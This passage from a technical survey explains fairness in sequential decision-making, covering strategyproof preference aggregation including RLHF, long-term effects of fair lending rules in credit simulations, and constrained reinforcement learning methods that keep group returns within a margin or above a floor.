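| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would renovate the hotel at once and Bob never would, but waiting two years gives the largest total. An ordinary policy chooses an action from the current state alone, and the unrenovated hotel is in the same state every year, so the policy cannot wait exactly two years. To do that, the agent has to count the years. An ordinary policy could instead renovate with probability 1/4 each year, which gives an average total of 13.67.

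Counting helps because the balance between the two owners shifts over time. A dollar that arrives after k years is worth (2/3)ᵏ to Alice and (1/3)ᵏ to Bob, so its value to Alice relative to Bob doubles every year, and eventually Alice's wishes outweigh Bob's. Bahmani and colleagues prove that, in general, the best policy ends up following the most patient party and uses the others' preferences only to break ties. Their algorithm finds this long-run policy, then works backwards to decide when to depart from it in the early years. It runs in polynomial time unless two discount factors are extremely close. Restricting the search to policies without memory makes the problem NP-hard, even for two parties with identical rewards.

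For social groups, this means that decisions favor impatient people early on and patient people permanently after that. This may be unfair if a group is impatient because its members are too poor or too old to wait.

Scale is a problem here too. A steady $3 million a year is worth 9 to Alice but only 4.5 to Bob, so adding their values gives Alice more influence from the start. Dividing each owner's value by what $1 million every year is worth to them changes the best plan from waiting two years to waiting three.

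### When groups misreport what they want

If a group's answers affect the policy, the group may gain by giving false ones. In the four-way Borda vote, T3 won with 4 points. If day commuters pretended to prefer T4 to T3, T3 would drop to 3 points and T2 would win with 3.5. This would raise day commuters' return from 5.5 to 7.

Normalising stops a group from gaining by doubling all its scores, but the group can still gain by misreporting some of them. When the city added up normalised scores, T2 beat T3 by 1.3 to 1.25. If night workers claimed that T2 was worth 3.75 to them instead of 4, T2's total would fall to 1.2 and the city would choose T3, the night workers' favourite.

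A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three alternatives can win, and the rule involves neither chance nor payments, the only strategyproof rule is to let one fixed voter decide. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for their volume-based rules. They add that manipulation would be difficult if the designer inferred rewards from behaviour, because people would have to act against their own interests to mislead the designer. Night workers, for example, would have to avoid buses they wanted to take.

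Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest person can make an existing method for learning a policy from several people's comparisons almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. In the proof, that person exaggerates a preference about something that does not matter to anyone, which pulls the policy away from what the others want. But any fully strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody can gain by lying, can in the worst case achieve as little as 1/k of the best total welfare for k people.

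They therefore settle for an approximately strategyproof method, which estimates each person's preference weights separately and takes the median of each weight. Exaggerating has little effect because raising a weight that is already above the median does not change the median. The policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, but only if each person's comparisons cover the possible outcomes well and the designer can adjust the features of the outcome independently.

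Another option is a random dictatorship, in which the designer draws one voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows that voter's wishes. Voters can't gain by lying, because their answers matter only if they are drawn, and then a lie can only hurt them. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that makes many separate choices between two options. They prove that random dictatorship belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules for such a model, called voting by issues. These rules hold a separate vote on each choice and count which option each person prefers, but not how strongly. The result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. It also treats the choices as separate, so it does not carry over directly to a bus controller, where holding one bus affects later decisions.

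The lottery's results can be achieved without giving anyone control of the whole system. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model that answers partly at random can give every person the same expected welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes.

A random dictatorship encourages honest reports, but it rules out any search for a compromise. If the city tossed a fair coin each day to choose between T1 and T3, day commuters would average 7.75 and night workers 3.25. Running T1 on one day in four and T2 on the others would keep the day commuters' average at 7.75 and raise the night workers' average to 3.5.

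The loss can be far larger when a small group cares intensely about something and the majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it has no upper limit in the worst case, but they find only limited losses in data on real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strong those preferences were. The 2,387 people in the language model data often disagreed about direction, and the strategyproof rule left some of them worse off than a model that chose at random.

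## Keeping the result fair as the policy changes the population

Rules for dividing benefits and combining preferences take the groups as they are when the designer measures them, but a policy changes the groups once it is in use. A loan can pay for training that raises a borrower's income, or become a debt that hurts their next application. People whom a lender keeps refusing may stop applying. Past decisions also limit the data the lender can learn from. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on these effects, which are known as feedback loops.

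Lending is the usual example, and nearly all the evidence comes from theory and simulation. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), this is because credit datasets record what happened under a single acceptance rule, and testing rules expected to harm real borrowers would be unethical and would conflict with fair-lending law.

### How equal lending can lower a group's scores

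Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. If the borrower repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is negative when p is below 2/3. Loans to people below that level lower their group's mean score, even if the bank lends to every group at the same rate.

For example, suppose a bank earns 1 from each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it breaks even when the probability of repayment is p = 0.8. A large group makes up 90% of the population and a small group the other 10%.

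| Chance of repaying | Share of large group | Share of small group | Bank's profit per loan | Score change per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 20% | 0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 20% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 60% | −2.5 | −82.5 |

The next table shows the most profitable way to follow each of four rules.

| Rule | Loans, large group | Loans, small group | Mean score change, small group | Profit given up |
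|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 60% | 20% | +10.5 | 0% |
| Equal lending rates | 60% | 60% | −4.5 | 21% |
| Equality of opportunity | 53% | 40% | +12 | 15% |
| Highest scores for the small group | 60% | 40% | +12 | 4% |

If the bank must lend to the same share of each group, it would lose more by cutting good loans to the large group than by making bad loans to the small one. It therefore lends to 60% of the small group, including people who will probably default. Equality of opportunity requires the bank to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Here that share is 64%, and the bank can reach it without lending to anyone whose chance of repaying is 0.3.

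Group size also affects the result. If the small group made up 30% of the population, bad loans to it would cost the bank more. The bank would then equalise lending rates at 40%, and the small group's mean score would rise by 12 points.

### The one-step model

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when such rules help or harm. In their model, a bank sets a score threshold for each group, and each loan changes the borrower's score once. As the bank lends to a larger share of a group, starting with the highest scorers, the change in the group's mean score rises to a peak and then falls, eventually below zero.

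A bank that cares only about profit never makes the change negative if it needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower needs to benefit. This is plausible, because the bank loses the amount it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only interest if the borrower repays. Requiring equal lending rates makes the bank lend more to the disadvantaged group. This helps the group if the bank was lending it too little, but harms it if the bank ends up lending too much, which is more likely when the group is small.

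Equality of opportunity usually has a similar but milder effect, though it can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If scores within that group are very unequal, most of the members who would repay may have high scores, so a profit-seeking bank may approve a larger share of them than of the other group's repayers. Equalising the shares then means fewer loans for the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither rule is always better, and show that both are more likely to help when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because it is then lending that group too little.

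"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tests its model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, assuming that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the mean score of Black borrowers. Equality of opportunity and profit-seeking did not, and their effects on that score were similar. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three rules lowered the mean score. At that ratio the bank needs a 91% chance of repayment, so it lends less to everyone and can match the white lending rate with fewer risky loans to Black borrowers.

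The model assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, and it covers a single round. The borrowers' scores and repayment rates are real, but the changes in their scores are simulated.

Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct rule, which raises the disadvantaged group's mean score as far as possible while limiting the bank's loss of profit. The last row of the table above shows the result. This rule gives the small group the same gain as equality of opportunity at about a quarter of the cost to the bank. To use it, a bank has to predict how loans affect scores.

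### A hundred rounds of lending

*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) extends this lending problem to 100 rounds. Srinivasan, a co-author, describes the results in the blog post *ML-fairness-gym* (2020). Borrowers could apply again, and their credit scores rose when they repaid and fell when they defaulted. A bank that followed equality of opportunity sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-seeking bank would have. The group got many more loans, but its credit scores fell further behind. Whether the rule helped the group therefore depends on whether the group's return is measured in loans or credit scores.

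D'Amour and colleagues also found that a policy can treat groups equally in every round but unequally overall. Suppose that in the first year a bank approves 50% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in the second year it approves 90%. Group A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the bank approves 320 of group A's 400, or 80%, but only 240 of group B's 400, or 60%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling data changes a comparison between groups.

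### Limiting the gap at every step or in the long run

A designer who uses reinforcement learning can plan for these effects and still require equal treatment at every step. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, maximise the decision-maker's total reward over H steps, subject to

P(accept at step h | group 1) = P(accept at step h | group 2) for every h from 1 to H.

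For equality of opportunity, the probabilities cover only people who are qualified at that step. Unlike the banks in the earlier models, this decision-maker considers how its decisions affect future applicants.

The algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities by counting past outcomes. It adds a bonus for situations it has rarely tried, and accepts everybody with at least a small probability so that it keeps learning about them. It allows a gap between the groups at first, because its estimates are poor, then tightens the limit. Deng and colleagues prove that the average loss of reward and the average violation of the constraint both shrink towards zero. The planning problem is generally NP-hard, so they solve an approximate version.

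They also acknowledge that such constraints don't solve the problem Liu and colleagues found. The harm arises because the institution's reward differs from the applicants' well-being, and planning ahead for that reward doesn't remove the difference.

A constraint on long-run outcomes instead limits the gap between groups in something people care about, such as income, after the policy has run for some time. It lets a lender treat the groups unequally for a while to help the poorer one catch up. But the groups may have to wait years for equality, and some people who bear the early inequality may never benefit.

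The effect of either kind of constraint depends on how people respond to decisions. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same constraint can have opposite long-run effects on the groups' qualification rates under different dynamics. For example, extra lending can raise a group's qualifications if the loans mostly pay for useful training, but lower them if the loans mostly end in default.

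Equality may not last once a policy achieves it. In the simplest model in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two groups with equal advantages are equal on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly drives them apart temporarily. If one group has even a very small advantage through its social network, the separation can become permanent. A lender would therefore have to keep checking the gap between groups even after it closes.

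### Why a fair policy may need memory

Suppose two districts compete for one extra night bus each week. A policy based only on the current week can choose the same district every time or toss a coin. After a year of coin tosses, the difference between the districts' totals has a standard deviation of √52, or about seven buses. A policy that records which district got the last bus can alternate, so the difference never exceeds one.

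In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) call fairness non-Markovian because whether the next decision is fair depends on earlier decisions as well as on the current state. They distinguish between fairness over the long term, at all times and at regular intervals. Giving one district the bus for the first half of the year and the other district the bus for the second half is fair over the year, but the gap reaches 26 buses at midyear. Alternating each week is fair over the year and at the end of every second week, and the gap at the end of the other weeks is one bus, the smallest possible.

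A designer can give the policy memory by adding a summary of the past to its state. To alternate between districts, the policy needs only the name of the last one served. The difference between the districts' running totals over a year could take up to 105 values, from −52 to 52, and the number of combinations grows quickly with more groups. More states usually require more training data, so Alamdari and colleagues developed an algorithm that generates some of that data itself.

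### Judging fairness without seeing who would have repaid

Many of these rules require the lender to know who would have repaid, but the lender learns this only for people who get a loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Checking only the accepted applicants doesn't solve it, because they all got loans. The approval rate among repayers in that sample is therefore 100% in every group, and a test of equality of opportunity always shows a gap of zero.

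Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, use a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. Errors in these predictions distort the measured gap. If the gap is the difference between the shares of each group that can repay, then

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀),

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is how far the model overestimates repayment among those people. Suppose the lender refuses 60% of group 1, with an overestimate of 10 percentage points, and 20% of group 0, with an overestimate of 5 points. The errors then add 6 − 1 = 5 points to group 1's position. If its true share is 5 points lower than group 0's, the measured gap is zero.

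An algorithm can therefore shrink the measured gap by changing whom it refuses, without helping anybody. The true gap stays below a margin if the measured gap and the error term are each below half that margin. The lender can't observe the error term, so the algorithm estimates it from accepted applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble refused ones. This works badly if the lender has never accepted anyone like the refused applicants, so the algorithm uses data from all its earlier policies and includes an incentive to accept unfamiliar applicants.

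In partly synthetic environments, the method achieved about the same fairness and reward as an agent that could see every true outcome. It assumes that the link between people's characteristics and their ability to repay stays the same over time, so a recession could invalidate its estimates.

### When people stop applying

*Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates loan applicants who may give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare. Without a fairness constraint, even a lender that knew who would repay seemed to become fairer over time, but only because disadvantaged applicants had dropped out.

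Palit and colleagues built a larger simulator, Eutopia, with 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose starting characteristics come from US income data. Repaying a loan adds to a borrower's wealth, while a default or a refusal leaves it unchanged. Each group applies more often when its mean wealth is higher and when its members have recently received loans. Men start out wealthier, so they apply more often.

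The researchers compared an ordinary learning algorithm with one that accounts for how applicants respond to its policy. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and then lent for another 3,000, with 200 rounds of decisions per episode. The table shows the second algorithm's results, averaged over ten runs.

| What the lender maximises | Profit, millions | Final wealth gap | Men's gain ÷ women's gain |
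|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a penalty for the wealth gap | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Profit and the poorer group's wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

The penalty for unequal opportunity stopped having any effect early on, once the lender approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates. But men applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in a given episode peaked at about 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. The penalty for the wealth gap continued to have an effect because men's more frequent applications kept reopening the gap. With this penalty, almost everyone received a loan at some point.

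The ordinary algorithm ended up approving nearly everyone under most objectives. This treated men and women alike at each decision, yet men's wealth grew about ten times as much as women's.

In the last row of the table, women gained about ten times as much as men. This looks like a failure of learning rather than of the max-min rule, because men had become the poorer group and more loans to them would have raised their wealth.

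Palit and colleagues say that their results reproduce the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues described, but the cause is different. In the earlier model, a group suffered because it received too many loans that its members couldn't repay. In Eutopia, a default doesn't harm the borrower, so a group can fall behind only by receiving too few successful loans. A bank that used Eutopia to choose a policy therefore wouldn't see the harm from lending too much.

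### What fairness costs over time

In Eutopia, the lender gave up about 35% of its profit to close the wealth gap. Two other papers from 2026 find that the loss from fairness can be much smaller in the long run, or even be fully offset by its benefits.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, require the groups' mean scores to differ by no more than a set margin after the lender's decisions. They prove that in a single round, the price of fairness can approach 100% as the margin shrinks. This can happen even if the groups start with almost identical score distributions, as long as the lender avoids loans that are expected to both lose money and lower the borrower's score.

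The loss can come from levelling down. Suppose all the profitable applicants belong to one group, and no loan would raise the other group's scores. Every profitable loan then widens the gap, so a bank that is not allowed to let the gap grow must refuse all of these loans.

Over many rounds, the bank can lend to everyone whose score should rise on average, including some applicants on whom it expects to lose money at first. In the example with the large and small groups, these are the applicants whose chance of repaying is between 2/3 and 0.8. As they repay, their scores rise towards the maximum and they become profitable, and the early losses shrink as a share of the total.

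Jabbari and Wang prove that the long-run price of fairness is then close to zero, but they need strong assumptions. The people the bank selects must be very unlikely to default, and their chance of defaulting must fall by at least two-thirds with each rise in their score. In a second version, the bank observes several loans before it updates a score, and the price is exactly zero under weaker assumptions. In both versions, the permitted gap must be wide enough to allow for people the bank never serves because a loan would harm both them and the bank.

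They also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, using repayment probabilities that violated the strictest assumption. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than three alternatives, one that maximised each round's profit and two that also limited the gap. None of the three planned ahead, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of planning from the effect of fairness.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when a fairer policy would also have been better for the lender. They start with policies that best balance fairness against the lender's losses on existing data, then judge each policy on the population it creates.

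Their argument concerns applicants on whom the bank expects to break even. If the bank earns 1 from a repayment and loses 5 on a default, these applicants have a 5/6 chance of repaying. Suppose that repaying raises an applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 0.9. That loan then earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If the applicant defaults on the first loan, the bank can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore brings an expected future profit of 5/6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.33, which the bank would miss by refusing the applicant.

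Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the US credit data, with a default again costing five times what a repayment earned. Their max-min fairness objective, which they weighted between 0 and 1, aims to reduce the refusal rate of the group refused most often. When a repayment added 75 points to a borrower's credit score, weights below about 0.19 were poor choices because a fairer policy cost the lender no more after one round of score changes. At a weight of about 0.19, the score threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. When a repayment added 150 points, the cutoff for poor weights rose to 0.27.

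The result was different when the lender equalised the groups' refusal rates, because it also raised the threshold for white applicants and lost profitable customers. Its later losses were therefore lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

The lender may also gain by harming applicants. In another test, scores could only fall, and the lender's loss counted wrong predictions. Lending more to Black applicants led to more defaults and lowered their ability to repay, so more of the lender's later refusals were correct and its accuracy improved. This apparent benefit disappeared when the loss counted only money gained and lost on loans.

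### Why the estimates disagree

The most important difference between these papers is whether a loan makes the borrower more likely to repay the next one. Suppose a bank earns 1 from a repayment and loses 4 on a default, and an applicant repays with probability 0.75. The first loan loses 0.25 on average. If repaying it raises the probability to 0.9, a second loan earns 0.5 on average. The bank has a 0.75 chance of being repaid and making that second loan, so its expected later gain is 0.375. With only one later loan, the first is worth making if the bank values each unit of profit in the next round at more than two-thirds of a unit now. If the probability stays at 0.75, the second loan also loses money on average, and lending is never worthwhile.

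Jabbari and Wang, like Valdrighi and colleagues, assume that people become better borrowers as they repay. In the Eutopia experiments, however, each person's chance of default is fixed, so lending to a risky applicant can lead to more applications but never makes that person less likely to default. This probably explains much of the lasting cost.

The quantity the lender must equalise also matters. Credit scores have a maximum, so a group that is ahead eventually stops rising and the other can catch up. Wealth in Eutopia has no maximum, and the richer group keeps applying more often, so the lender has to keep counteracting the gap.

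The papers also count losses differently. Valdrighi and colleagues compare losses only after the population has changed, which leaves out the lender's loss in the first round. That loss is tiny if the threshold moves slightly below the break-even point, but it may be substantial if the threshold falls by 75 points. Their main simulations also deduct 50 points from the score of anyone the bank refuses. With this penalty, a loan leaves an applicant with a better score, on average, than a refusal would if the chance of repaying is above 0.44. Without it, as Liu and colleagues assumed, the chance has to be above 0.67.

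All three models have a single lender, but real borrowers can take their improved scores to another lender. If only half came back in the example above, the expected later gain would fall from 0.375 to about 0.19, less than the initial loss of 0.25. A bank might then refuse to invest in people even though banks as a whole would profit from it. This gives a regulator or a public lender a reason to share the initial loss.

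*FairSense* (2025), a method for simulating long-term fairness, describes such simulations as "what-if" analyses that are only as valid as their model of the environment. Before relying on any of these estimates, a lender would need evidence about whether its own borrowers become more likely to repay after a first loan, and how many return.

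## Training a single policy to treat groups fairly

After choosing a fairness rule, the designer needs an algorithm that can find a policy to meet it. If the rule limits the gap between groups, the algorithm can treat that limit as a constraint. If the rule guarantees a floor to a huge number of overlapping groups, the algorithm can keep adjusting the groups' weights until every group reaches it. If the rule uses a welfare score such as Nash welfare, the algorithm can try to maximise the score directly. A designer who cannot change the learning algorithm, such as a regulator overseeing a bank, may still be able to change the rewards it learns from.

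The evidence for all these methods consists of proofs and simulations. In many of the simulations, the "social groups" are robots with different bodies.

### Parity as a constraint

Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy that earns a decision-maker the most while keeping group returns close together:

maximise J(l) subject to |Jᵢ(r) − Jⱼ(r)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups i and j.

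Here l is the decision-maker's reward and r is the reward of the people affected. For a bank, l might be profit, while r might be 1 for each loan an applicant receives. Groups may differ in their starting distribution and transitions, but nobody changes group during an episode.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, this problem is a linear programme. Its unknowns are the occupancy measures of each group at each step of the episode, and the returns are linear in them. The limit on the gap is linear too when written as two conditions, Jᵢ − Jⱼ ≤ ε and Jⱼ − Jᵢ ≤ ε. The designer then gets the policy as in the bus example, by dividing each action's share by the total for its state.

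For example, the city's timetables gave day commuters and night workers returns of (10, 2) under T1, (7, 4) under T2, (5.5, 4.5) under T3 and (4, 4) under T4. Suppose the city allows a gap of at most 2 between the groups' average returns and can choose a timetable each day. The linear programme's solution is to run T2 on half the days and T3 on the rest, so day commuters average 6.25 and night workers 4.25. The total is 10.5, compared with 10 for T3, the best single timetable within the allowed gap.

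The resulting policy uses group membership to choose actions, which US credit law mostly forbids. A designer could require the same action probabilities for every group, but that constraint compares ratios of occupancy measures, so the problem would no longer be linear and could be much harder to solve.

### Staying fair while learning

Usually the designer does not know the transition probabilities, so the algorithm has to learn them by acting. An ordinary learner explores by trying actions that might turn out well, some of which may treat a group badly. Satija and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would stay within the margin in every episode, including the early ones.

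Their algorithm estimates each group's return optimistically by adding a bonus to the reward for each situation and action, and pessimistically by subtracting the same amount. The bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the algorithm has observed that situation and action. The algorithm may use a policy only if no group's optimistic return exceeds another group's pessimistic return by more than ε.

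Suppose the margin is 2 and the algorithm estimates that a policy gives group A 6.5 and group B 5, a gap of 1.5. If each estimate could be wrong by 0.5, the true gap could be as large as 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, so the algorithm rejects the policy. If the estimates were 6 and 5, the largest possible gap would be 2 and the algorithm could use the policy. Optimistic estimates for both groups would not give this protection, because the added amounts would cancel out in the gap, however uncertain the estimates were.

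At the start, the algorithm has so little data that it would reject every policy. Satija and colleagues therefore assume that the designer already has a policy with a known gap ε₀ smaller than ε. The algorithm runs this policy until the same cautious comparison shows that its gap is at most (ε + ε₀)/2. After that, it picks the allowed policy with the highest optimistic estimate of the decision-maker's return.

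A bank could start by lending to everyone, which gives both groups the same number of loans, so the gap between them is 0. But this would be expensive for the bank, and people who default might end up worse off. Without a fair starting policy, an algorithm that knows nothing about its environment could break the limit in its first episode. The strongest theoretical guarantee is then that violations become rarer over time.

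Satija and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as desired, none of the policies the algorithm runs exceeds the margin. The guarantee covers expected returns, so one group can still do worse by chance in a particular episode. They also prove that regret over K episodes grows roughly in proportion to √K, plus a fixed amount for the time spent on the starting policy. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero.

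The guarantee requires a very large amount of data. The formula for the bonus multiplies the basic uncertainty by 1 plus the product of the number of groups, the number of states and the number of steps. With two groups, ten credit scores and twenty decisions per episode, the multiplier is 401. Reducing the bonus to 0.01 for a single situation and action at a single step would take at least (401/0.01)² ≈ 1.6 billion observations of that combination, far more than any lender has.

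### The lending test

Satija and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated bank with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Repaying a loan raises an applicant's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Being refused a loan can also lower the score, but only for disadvantaged applicants. The disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants.

With all three mixes, the algorithm learned to perform well with almost no violations. The comparison algorithm also began with the fair starting policy, but then put its best estimates into the linear programme with no allowance for error. It had very low regret but broke the fairness limit many times, so a company that judged the two algorithms only by profit during training would choose it.

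The constraint in this test is based on the number of loans, so an algorithm can satisfy it in every episode and still cause the harm from excessive lending that Liu and colleagues described.

### Neural networks and levelling down

A linear programme needs a separate unknown for every combination of state and action, which is impossible when states are images or continuous measurements. For these problems, Satija and colleagues adapt proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. Each group has its own policy, and the algorithm updates one at a time. Because each step is small, the algorithm can use data from the current policy to predict how much the update will change that group's return, and therefore whether the gap will stay within the margin.

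They tried two versions. FOC-PPO first works out the best permitted update and then fits the network to it, which gives an approximate limit on how badly an update can break the constraint. Lagrangian-PPO, which has no comparable limit, subtracts a penalty for breaking the constraint and adjusts the size of the penalty during training.

In one experiment, the groups were three versions of a simulated running robot: the standard one, one with feet twice as large, and one with ten times the friction. With a moderate margin, ordinary PPO exceeded the limit, while both fair versions stayed within it throughout training. FOC-PPO earned slightly more reward than Lagrangian-PPO.

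In a second experiment, small and large agents moved through a maze with a shortcut that only the small ones could fit through. Each step carried a penalty of 0.05, so the margin of 0.5 was equivalent to about ten steps. The initial random policy already favoured the small agents, so the algorithms had no fair policy to start from, and all had a large gap at first. The fair versions later brought the gap within the margin, partly by delaying the small agents' progress until the large ones had learned to reach the goal.

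This is levelling down, since slowing the small agents did not help the large ones. Satija and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using their algorithms where levelling down would be unacceptable. They suggest that future methods could change the environment as well as the policy. In the maze, that might mean widening the shortcut.

### Fairness across several tasks

A policy that is fair on one task may be unfair on another. A recommender system might give two age groups equally attractive links but hold the long-term interest of only one. Song and colleagues extend the constraint to keep the gap within ε on every task, and the algorithm maximises the sum of returns over all tasks and groups. The starting policy must now be fair on every task, which makes it harder to find.

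Their algorithm for small problems has the same kind of guarantee against violations. Apart from logarithmic factors, the part of its regret that grows with the number of episodes K is at most proportional to

|Z| · H³ / (ε − ε₀) × √(|S|³ · |A| · K),

where |Z|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of groups, states and actions, and H is the number of steps. The formula shows the value of a starting policy well inside the margin. If ε − ε₀ is half as large, the bound doubles, and it takes four times as many episodes to bring the average loss per episode back to the same level.

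Song and colleagues tested this on a simulated river with seven positions, in which two groups swim against different currents. One task rewards reaching the far end, and the other rewards passing the third position. Both require swimming in the same direction. Yet when Satija and colleagues' single-task algorithm was trained on the first task, it was fair on that task and clearly unfair on the second.

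They then compared neural-network versions on six pairs of simulated robots that had to run forwards and backwards. To make the comparison fairer, they let the single-task method alternate its constraint between the two tasks. Constraining both tasks at once reduced the larger of the two fairness violations by 17% to 58%, depending on the pair. But the remaining violations ranged from 166 to 589 units of reward, so the strict guarantee for small problems did not hold for these robots. Some pairs also combined very different machines, such as a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, so the results are weak evidence about differences between groups of people.

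### A game for very many groups

Comparing every pair of groups becomes impractical when there are thousands of combinations of age, income, disability and other attributes. Eaton and colleagues replace these comparisons with a minimum reward α for every group and treat training as a repeated game between two algorithms, a learner and a regulator. Each state belongs to one or more groups, and a reward earned there counts for all of them. For example, a reward for serving a poor neighbourhood with many old people counts for poor areas, areas with many old people, and areas that are both.

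The game's score is called a Lagrangian. It adds a weighted term for each group to the total return:

total return + Σ λ_g × (return of group g − α).

The learner chooses a policy to maximize this score. The regulator chooses the weights λ_g to minimize it, subject to a cap on their sum. If some group is below the floor, the regulator does best to put all the permitted weight on the group furthest below. If every group has reached the floor, it sets all the weights to zero.

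For any fixed weights, the learner's problem is an ordinary one with a modified reward:

r(s, a) + Σ λ_g × (r(s, a) · g(s) − α/H),

where g(s) is 1 if state s belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. In effect, each reward is multiplied by 1 plus the weights of the groups that receive it, and then a constant is subtracted. Any standard learning algorithm can handle this. The designer can therefore keep existing software and call it once per round with new weights.

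Suppose the city wants a floor of 4.25 for each group in the timetable example. Day commuters are above it under T1, T2 and T3, so only night workers need extra weight. With weight λ on their return, T2 scores 11 + 4λ and T3 scores 10 + 4.5λ, apart from a constant. For λ between 0.5 and 2, the learner runs T2, which leaves night workers at 4, so the regulator raises the weight. Above 2, the learner switches to T3, which gives them 4.5, and the regulator lowers the weight again. Over many rounds, the average approaches an even mix of T2 and T3, which gives night workers exactly 4.25.

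The regulator also has to find the worst-off group. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are over a million combinations, so Eaton and colleagues assume the regulator has an optimisation routine that can search them without checking each one. With such a routine and a good learner, they prove that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. This result covers small problems, and large ones whose groups are combinations of yes-or-no attributes. For other kinds of groups, they offer a simpler procedure in which each player responds to the other's average behaviour so far. It converges eventually, but could in theory be extremely slow.

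Eaton and colleagues tested the simpler procedure on a small network of connected points, where an agent moves along the connections or stays where it is. The reward per step is 0.1 in the least connected group of points, 0.2 in the middle group and 0.3 in the best connected. An ordinary learner goes to a well-connected point and stays there, so the other two groups get almost nothing. The researchers set a minimum of 0.04 per step for each group. All three groups reached it within a few rounds and stayed above it for the rest of the run.

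A rough calculation from the rewards suggests that guaranteeing each group 0.04 per step lowers the total reward by about a third. To reach that floor, the agent must spend at least 40% of its time on the poorest group and another 20% on the middle group. Spending the remaining 40% at the highest-reward points earns 0.12, so the total is at most 0.20 per step instead of 0.30. The highest possible floor is about 0.055, at which all three groups earn the same.

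The experiment shows that the game can enforce floors, but its three groups did not overlap, so only the theory covers the case of thousands of intersecting groups.

### When a mixture hides unfair policies

The game produces a mixture of the learner's policies, from which the designer draws one at random and runs it. In the timetable example, the mixture gives night workers 4.25 on average, but they would fall below the floor whenever the city drew T2. Drawing a new timetable every morning would even out the difference within weeks, but if the city drew one and kept it for ten years, night workers might spend the whole decade below the floor.

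Eaton and colleagues' remedy is to count shortfalls and ignore surpluses. Whether this works depends on when the designer takes the average. Averaging the returns of policies T2 and T3 first gives 4.25, so there is no shortfall. But if the designer calculates each policy's shortfall first, T2 has 0.25 and T3 has 0, which average 0.125, so the mixture of the two fails.

Eaton and colleagues average the returns first in their formal statement of the problem, and they note that the remedy permits exactly the same mixtures as before. Their guarantee therefore still allows a mixture of individually unfair policies. To exclude such mixtures, a designer has to calculate the shortfall separately for each policy. In the timetable example, only T3 would then qualify, and the total would fall from 10.5 to 10.

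In small problems, the designer can instead average the occupancy measures of the policies and compute the single policy that has this average. This policy makes its random choices during the run instead of once at the start, and gives each group the same expected return as it would get from the mixture. No group's return then depends on a single draw, although chance can still favour one group in a particular run.

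### Why welfare does not break into steps

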